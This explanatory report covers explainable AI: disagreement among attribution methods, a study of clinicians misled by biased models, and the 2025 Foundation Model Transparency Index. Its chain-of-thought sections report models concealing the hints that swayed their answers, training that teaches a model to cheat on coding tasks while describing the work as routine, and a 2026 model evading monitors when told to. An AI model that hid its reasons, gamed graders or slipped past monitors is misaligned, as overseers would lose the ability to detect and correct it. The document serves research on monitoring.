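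Nearly all of the interviewees thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, so the researchers based their measures on what the interviewees did compare. The simplest measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. If one explanation lists, in order, fever, shadow and age, and another lists shadow, age and white-cell count, they share two of three inputs, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement also requires the shared inputs to be in the same positions. Neither shared input is in this example, so rank agreement is zero.

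They then compared six methods on four data sets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model or data. In a further study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to trust. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. This disagreement is a problem for a legal duty to give the reasons for a decision, because a company can choose its method after seeing the results, and an outsider would struggle to show that the choice was wrong.

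*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This would save data scientists from choosing between explanations. But agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because methods that share a flaw can make the same mistake. Seth and Sankarapu cite later work that links the disagreements to the choice of baseline, as in the example of the 80-year-old.

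### Clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. This assumes that a clinician who sees bad reasoning will reject the advice. Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in December 2023.

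Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey. Each read up to nine short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that matched the reference diagnosis.

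Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, as a baseline. In the next six, they saw a model's score from 0 to 100 for each disease. Three of these six cases used a reasonably accurate standard model, and three used a deliberately biased one. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the study's registry entry, describes the three biases. One model always gave a high score for pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third did so for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant met only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model. Participants did not know which type of model they were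 seeing.

The study randomly assigned 231 participants to see the scores alone and 226 to also see a Grad-CAM heatmap on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. The table gives the results. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
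| No AI | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Participants lost 11.3 points with the biased models, far more than they gained with the standard model. Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have helped somewhat or made things slightly worse. Even the top of the interval is well short of the full loss. Only one of the three scores in each case was biased, so the averages probably understate the damage to that diagnosis. Heatmaps might also have added a little to the benefit of the standard model, though the two intervals overlap widely.

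### Why the heatmaps did not protect them

The heatmaps were probably not at fault, since Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test and these maps did reveal what the biased models were using. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one X-ray scored by a model that had learned to predict age, although the researchers presented its output as a score for pneumonia. The heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

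Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team had meant these explanations to look obviously wrong and had expected participants to notice. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to see that the highlighted area is irrelevant, infer that the model's score is therefore unreliable, and disregard the score. The map helps only with the first step, by showing which area the model relied on. The clinician still has to work out why a collarbone would matter, and nothing on the image indicates that the model was really estimating age.

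According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two thirds of participants also did not know that patient demographics could systematically bias an AI model, so they had no reason to look for such a fault. Most of the loss in accuracy came from diagnosing diseases in patients who did not have them, as would be expected if participants accepted scores that were too high.

Other experiments suggest that people follow wrong advice from computers even in their own area of expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Doctors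 vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as especially responsive to a treatment. Most doctors did not override the classification, even after watching recoveries that contradicted it.

The Michigan study has limits. It was a web survey, so participants' decisions had no consequences for real patients, and they could not ask a colleague for a second opinion. They were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were not specialists in reading X-rays. The biases tested were extreme. A subtler bias would be harder to spot on a heatmap, which makes the result more worrying, but a subtly biased model would presumably give wrong advice less often.

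### Simple models that people can see through

Heatmaps may just be a poor way to explain a model, and people might do better if they could see the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) tested this in a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone got predictions from functionally identical models. The experiments varied only whether a model used few or many inputs and whether participants could see how it worked.

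People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions when that would have benefited them. People who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence against explanations as a safeguard than the hospital study. An attribution method may misdescribe a model, but these participants saw the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation cannot account for the result.

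In a later experiment, reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants used explanations to judge which of two models was more accurate. The simplest method of explanation worked best, but the number of inputs it showed had no detectable effect, which suggests that having few inputs does not always help. Participants who got random explanations still chose correctly 54.8% of the time, so real explanations have to beat that figure, which is slightly above chance.

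### Trials in which explanations helped

Explanations have helped users in some experiments. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of AI. Adding saliency maps raised their accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and improved their ability to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones. The results may differ from those of the Michigan study partly because these readers were radiologists, who interpret X-rays for a living and may know at once that a highlighted area is irrelevant.

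The same article also defends these explanations more broadly, arguing that human experts give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and we rely on them anyway. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects all after-the-fact explanations for being approximate. It is less convincing as a reason to trust an untested model, because a doctor's reasons come with years of training and a record of past results. The article also acknowledges that these explanations cannot reliably reveal that a model depends on misleading patterns in its data, which is what the Michigan clinicians needed them to do.

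*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 118 participants preferred counterfactual explanations to LIME and another attribution method on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but they were not experts, and their ratings measure plausibility.

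Results also depend heavily on which cases a trial includes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the AI's advice in that pilot was always correct. In such a trial, anything that persuades people to follow the advice will raise their accuracy, including a confident but baseless explanation. Only a trial that includes wrong advice can show whether explanations help people reject it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes a trial that included wrong advice, in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But in three of the 11 studies that the review groups under well-calibrated trust, people sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly if they found its explanations very reassuring or were short of time.

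### Better tests for auditors, and better uses for developers

Seth and Sankarapu accept most of the criticism of current tests and conclude that the field needs better ones. They argue that an auditor currently has to accept almost any explanation because there is no agreed measure of quality. They propose core benchmarks for properties such as faithfulness and stability, extra tests for each industry, and checks to stop developers from tuning the settings until they pass. They concede that medicine and finance need different things from an explanation, and that automatic scores may miss what an expert would notice.

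This would be a real improvement for purposes such as credit notices, because a standard test of faithfulness would let an auditor check whether a lender's reasons are accurate. Auditors also need to check because people can deliberately build systems that give misleading explanations. The case is weaker for safety, since even the biased pneumonia model's heatmaps might have scored well. An insurer deciding whether to cover a hospital's model could ask for its faithfulness score, but would mainly need to know how often the model leads to a wrong diagnosis.

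Explanations seem more useful to the people who build models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The prediction may well have been accurate at that hospital, but it could have failed badly anywhere with different visiting habits. The article also describes how DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and other tools to examine models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest images.

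Unlike a clinician at the bedside, developers can look at explanations for thousands of patients at once, so a strange factor stands out as a pattern. They also have time to test a suspicion by changing the input and running the model again. If the priest's visit turns out to affect the model's output, they can remove that input and retrain the model before any patient depends on it.

Developers could find the biases in the Michigan study from the model's outputs, without a heatmap. A developer who counted false alarms for pneumonia separately in patients over and under 80 would have found the fault. After the study, Jabbour advised researchers to validate models carefully for bias before deployment.

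## Language models that explain their own answers

The reader of a heatmap has to work out why a collarbone should matter, but a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give a reason in a sentence. If asked why it advised against a loan, it will answer in fluent prose and simplify the answer on request. Language models therefore easily meet the first two NIST principles, which require a system to give a reason and make it understandable. But their fluency is not evidence that they meet the third, which requires the reason to be the real one.

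Researchers often present a model's written reasoning as a way to interpret the model anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built such reasoning into a model or data set did so. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

If a user asks a language model to explain an answer it gave, the model reads the conversation so far, including that answer, and writes a justification that fits. It can do the same for an answer somebody else typed in, so the justification may have nothing to do with how the answer was produced.

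A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out in ordinary language before it answers. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. The text becomes part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so it can affect the answer and is more likely to be the real reason for it than an explanation written afterward.

A model's written reasoning sometimes has to affect its answer, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which put each new word through a fixed number of layers of calculation. Results from the later layers can get back to the earlier ones only if the model writes them down and reads them again. A long enough series of steps must therefore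 pass through the text, much as most people can add 3 and 4 in their heads but need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from the propensity to think out loud, where a model writes out reasoning that it does not need, as it may on easier questions. Even when a model has to think out loud, the text is guaranteed to contain only some of the relevant reasoning, and people may not understand it.

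Some developers show users only a summary of the chain of thought. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can leave out hesitations and corrections and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### The hint test

The most common test of whether a chain of thought is faithful has four steps:

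1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a tester asks 500 questions and a professor's hint moves 120 answers to the hinted option. The model mentions the professor in its reasoning in 36 of those cases, so the faithfulness rate is 30%. In the other 84, it gives other reasons for the hinted option and doesn't mention the professor. The tester excludes the remaining 380 questions because the hint didn't visibly change the answer.

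A careful tester would also repeat the questions without a hint, because some answers change by chance. If 12 of the 500 answers moved to the same option anyway, then the professor didn't cause roughly 12 of the 120 switches, and the reasoning for those was accurate in leaving him out.

Unlike the automatic tests of feature attributions, the hint test checks the model's reasoning against a known cause, the hint that the tester planted. But it shows only whether the reasoning mentions that hint, and planted hints are rare in ordinary use.

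The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Miles Turpin and co-authors published in 2023. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a critical forum essay, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers in the preceding worked examples. The feature changed the models' answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

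### What the hint tests found

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied the test to reasoning models in its 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. It used six types of hint and questions from two standard exams for AI models, MMLU and GPQA. Young (2026) reports the main results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not evidence of a complete one. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded using the hint. The models learned to use the hints more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

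Young then ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not clearly higher for larger models.

These rates come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In a second method, Young first searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table compares the two methods for the five hints that consisted of added text.

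| Hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

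Nearly all the chains of thought mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as relying on him. A chain of thought that mentions his view and then claims to reach the same answer independently would pass the word search but could fail with the judge. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first on the word search, with 98.9%, and seventh with the judge, at 68.3%. Nobody checked either method against human labels, so it is hard to know which is more accurate.

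Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed between the two tests. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so a buyer could compare two developers' rates only if both had used the same test.

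Young also compared the chain of thought with the answer the user gets. A simple word count, less reliable than the judge, found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young reads this as suppression, but a model answering a multiple-choice question may also have little reason to discuss the professor in its reply. Either way, someone who reads only the reply would not learn what changed the answer.

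Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a cue in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' responses to ordinary questions, such as using different arguments to justify the same answer to two logically opposed questions. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

### Leaving something out

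The main objection to the hint test is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reproduced the usual result with three small models: the test marked at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed, as it should if the text mattered. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one.

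They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions it. Similarly, a loan officer whose manager has hinted that he should refuse a loan may read the file more harshly, find fault with the applicant's debts, and refuse her because of them. His written reasons did lead to his decision, but they leave out the manager's hint.

Zaman and Srivastava's third argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% after 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that the omissions came mostly from compression. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its attempts would also reach about 89% after 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). For the two less conspicuous hints they tried, extra attempts made little difference.

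Whether an omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. The applicant needs to know about the manager, and under Weller's definition a faithful explanation cannot hide important details. Someone watching a model for dangerous behaviour may need much less, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but suggests treating the text as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as a narrative about the model's reasoning, and asking whether it contains enough for developers to monitor the model. METR's experiments suggested that it might.

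### Monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, usually another language model, can predict or detect a particular behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that models that cheat or sabotage a task often write openly about doing so in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Such a chain of thought can be enough for a monitor to detect the behaviour even if it describes the model's whole computation poorly.

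"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asks developers to build tests of how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. It also cautions that a benign-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety on tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

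*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed an easy way to estimate how well a chain of thought can be monitored. A language model scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and on coverage (whether it contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer). Five models from 2025 scored between 95% and almost 100% on both. The test used only hard questions that the models had answered correctly, and a well-argued chain of thought that left out a hint could still get full marks. Emmons and colleagues present the measure as an early warning of declining readability, to use alongside tests with models that try to avoid detection.

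OpenAI measures detection directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its three kinds of test:

- In intervention tests, the monitor judges whether a change such as an added hint influenced the answer.
- In process tests, it identifies the steps the model took, for instance which theorem it used in a proof.
- In outcome tests, it predicts a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

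Besides exam hints, the interventions include stored information about a user that might sway a recommendation, and suggestions that push the model towards a wrong moral judgement, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026).

In its basic form, the score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of unaffected cases it clears. If a hint swayed 50 answers and the monitor catches 40 of them, the first share is 0.8. If it also clears 45 of 50 unaffected answers, the second is 0.9, and the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all 50 swayed answers but clears none of the others, so it scores 0. The hint test has no such penalty for false alarms.

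A monitor's good score may not depend on the model's reasoning at all. Li and colleagues tested a monitor that correctly separated answers changed by an authority's opinion from unchanged ones, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. It is therefore useful that OpenAI also reports how well monitors perform when given only the model's actions.

Monitors can also fail when they have all the information they need. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave three OpenAI models computer code, a smaller model's analysis of its security flaws, and the correct answer. The three voted on whether the analysis was right, partly right or wrong. They matched the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three sets of analyses, they labelled only 4 of the 34 wrong ones as wrong. All three accepted one that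 attributed a flaw to a mechanism that does not exist, presumably because it read like competent security work.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports monitoring failures on hard prediction tasks where the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. If the grader scores only the result, training mainly shapes the reasoning to help get the result right.

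Suppose the grader also reads the reasoning and takes off points whenever a model writes that it is going to cheat on a coding task. The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating while describing the work as routine. If honest work is harder, training may favour the second. A person who then compares the reasoning before and after training will think it has much improved, because the admissions are gone. But the model still cheats, so its reasoning has become more plausible and less faithful.

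Korbak and colleagues describe two less direct ways to get the same result. Training a model's final answers to please people may also affect its reasoning, because the same network writes both. Showing users the reasoning could also make a system harder to check, because developers would be under pressure to make the reasoning look safe to avoid legal and reputational trouble. Korbak and colleagues therefore make no recommendation on whether to publish it.

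OpenAI's stated practice is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. However, its *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* disclosed that some graders had read the reasoning during the training of models the company later released. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

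Training on reasoning is not necessarily harmful. Korbak and colleagues accept that it might make models reason more safely and call for research on the trade-off. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained a small model to reason more faithfully on questions with hints, and a monitor's score rose from 0.47 to 0.82 on test questions. This result came from a single run on one kind of task. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers who optimize for the hint test will get models that mention hints, which is easier to achieve than reasoning that reflects everything behind an answer.

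### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions also did worse, but those that saw only actions and final answers did better.

Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests, but it remained in a test with health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, as in a failed hint test. Astra's final answers in that test cited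 the opinion more often than Sol's did, the reverse of the pattern Young found.

Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning, and it is better at controlling the reasoning it does write. OpenAI measures this control by giving a model instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model, in 1.7%. An earlier OpenAI post was titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but that reassurance no longer holds for Astra, the company's flagship. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text.

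OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitors. That fairly describes the evasion results, but monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests, where nobody gave Astra a reason to hide anything.

OpenAI released the model anyway because other tests suggested that it behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra might have received fewer flags just because it is harder to monitor, but this concern is limited because serious misbehaviour here meant actions such as deleting data without permission, and monitors that see only actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

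The cause of the change is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of the reasoning took place, so keeping graders away from it may be necessary to preserve monitorability but was apparently not enough. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts were alarmed by Astra's reported use of looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing each word and so leave room for more unwritten reasoning. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI, however, is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

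OpenAI published the decline, as Korbak and colleagues had asked. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of them. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools. It says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well behaved, and promises more detail in the coming months. If it publishes that limit before testing its next model, the score could work like the error budgets that site reliability engineers use, with a consequence set before the result is known.

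## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders know that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor only because OpenAI published the test results. Developers differ widely in how much they publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on it with 100 yes-or-no questions. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produce it. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that people can adapt to many uses, such as the models behind chatbots.)

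The index has had three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The third was still the latest in late July 2026, according to the project's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

### How a company earns its points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls the questions indicators and sorts them into three groups. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into a model, including training data, human labour, computing power and money. The 30 model indicators cover the model itself, its capabilities and risks, and how the company released it. The 36 downstream indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it reports incidents. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the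 point, and an example of a good answer.

The team asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model. Seven did, and the team wrote reports for six others from the companies' publications, such as websites, model cards and filings to regulators. The rest declined or did not reply. One company said it was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses.

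Two researchers then independently scored every answer as 0 or 1. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and settled the others by discussion. The team sent each company its provisional scores and invited it to correct or add to its answers. Companies changed their answers to about 19 indicators on average, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points. A company's final score is the number of indicators it earned.

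A company can earn a point for information it does not have. For example, a company that rents computers may not know how much energy they used, but it gets the point if it admits this and names the supplier that would know. A company also usually gets the point if it clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

Three of the indicators show the range from disclosure to conduct. "Compute provider" covers whether the company discloses who supplied its computing power. "Risks evaluation" covers whether it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model, which is close to a measure of conduct. "Open weights" measures conduct directly, by whether the company let anyone download the model's weights. Four companies scored as follows in 2025.

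| Indicator | IBM | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Risks evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Open weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI and xAI tie. OpenAI earned its point by testing a model for risks and publishing the results, while xAI earned its point by stating that it used its own computers.

The scorers do not judge what the risk tests found. IBM's answer listed scores of 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better, for seven kinds of harm such as deception and violent content. The definition sets no minimum score, so IBM would presumably have earned the same point with much lower scores. A developer that tested more thoroughly but kept the results private would not have earned the point. A point for open weights is hard to interpret as a sign of safety, because anyone who can download a model can examine it for faults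 but can also try to strip out its safeguards.

### The 2025 results

The 13 companies' average score was 40.69, which appears as 40 or 41 in summaries of the index. The last column of the table is the total for ten of the 100 indicators, five on risks and five on mitigations, which are measures taken in the model itself to reduce those risks.

| Company | Who wrote the report | Total (of 100) | Risks and mitigations (of 10) |
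|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | Company | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Index team | 46 | 7 |
| Google | Company | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Company | 39 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Company | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | Index team | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | Company | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Index team | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Index team | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | Index team | 14 | 0 |
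| xAI | Index team | 14 | 0 |

(Wan and colleagues give two totals each for Anthropic, 43 and 46, and for Meta, 28 and 31. Only the higher figures produce their published average.)

Companies disclose least about what went into their models. They earned 27% of the upstream points on average, compared with 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points. IBM earned all 34 and was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data.

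The companies also publish more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests at release, but only four published risk tests, and three published evidence on whether their mitigations worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results may help somebody sue the company. Even the capability results are hard to interpret, because a high score may partly reflect memorization and no company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

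The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that focus on consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues think business customers give developers a stronger reason to disclose, because a firm that builds a model into its own product takes on its risks and wants to know about them beforehand.

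All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as the others. That cannot fully explain why the business-focused companies scored higher, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own reports and averaged only 36. But Amazon, one of the four, scored about the same as Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the gap depends on just the other three.

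Readers can also learn little about the most powerful models from IBM's lead. IBM estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. The companies with the most to hide from competitors may therefore also have the models that could do the most harm.

### Why the average fell

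The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret than the later fall because the indicators stayed the same. In 2023 the team relied on information that companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports, and they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of these points were easy to earn, such as those for clarifying that a company had not used human labour to create training data. But several companies also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

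The fall in 2025 is much harder to interpret because the criteria had changed, as Stanford University (2025) mentioned when announcing it. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. The team had also made the criteria stricter. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

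The group of companies also changed. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49 in 2025. Seven of them lost points and two gained, and the average loss across all nine was about six points, roughly a third of the fall in the overall average. Most of the rest came from replacing five companies with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 21.5.

Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, the largest drop of any company, but Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025. Its flagship model had also changed from one that anyone could download to one that nobody outside the company could. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence of growing secrecy, because Meta wrote its own report both times. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that included the kinds of request the model should refuse, but it published no such report for Llama 4.

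The clearest evidence comes from individual answers. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 neither company answered the question it had answered the year before. But IBM and Writer gained 31 and 16 points, even though the criteria were stricter. Some important developers have clearly become more secretive, but we cannot conclude from the averages that the industry as a whole discloses a third less than it did.

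Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025.

### Model cards and system cards

Much of the evidence for a transparency score comes from model cards. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019, with standard sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". The format spread after Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, adopted it.

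Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compared the contents of model cards with guidelines on ethical AI. They drew up a list of 43 items a developer might document, based on 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, and a set of existing cards and studies of them. They then read ten cards from Hugging Face, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models that were popular in early 2025. Together, the praised cards covered 13 of the 43 items, and the popular models' cards covered 11.

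None of the ten cards explained how people could interpret the model's predictions, although nearly all the guidelines asked for this. The omission is partly due to Google's original template, which covers only 20 of the 43 items. Explainability isn't one of them, so a developer could fill in every section without mentioning it. The cards were better at helping people use a model. All ten described the data, training or performance, and most gave instructions or sample code.

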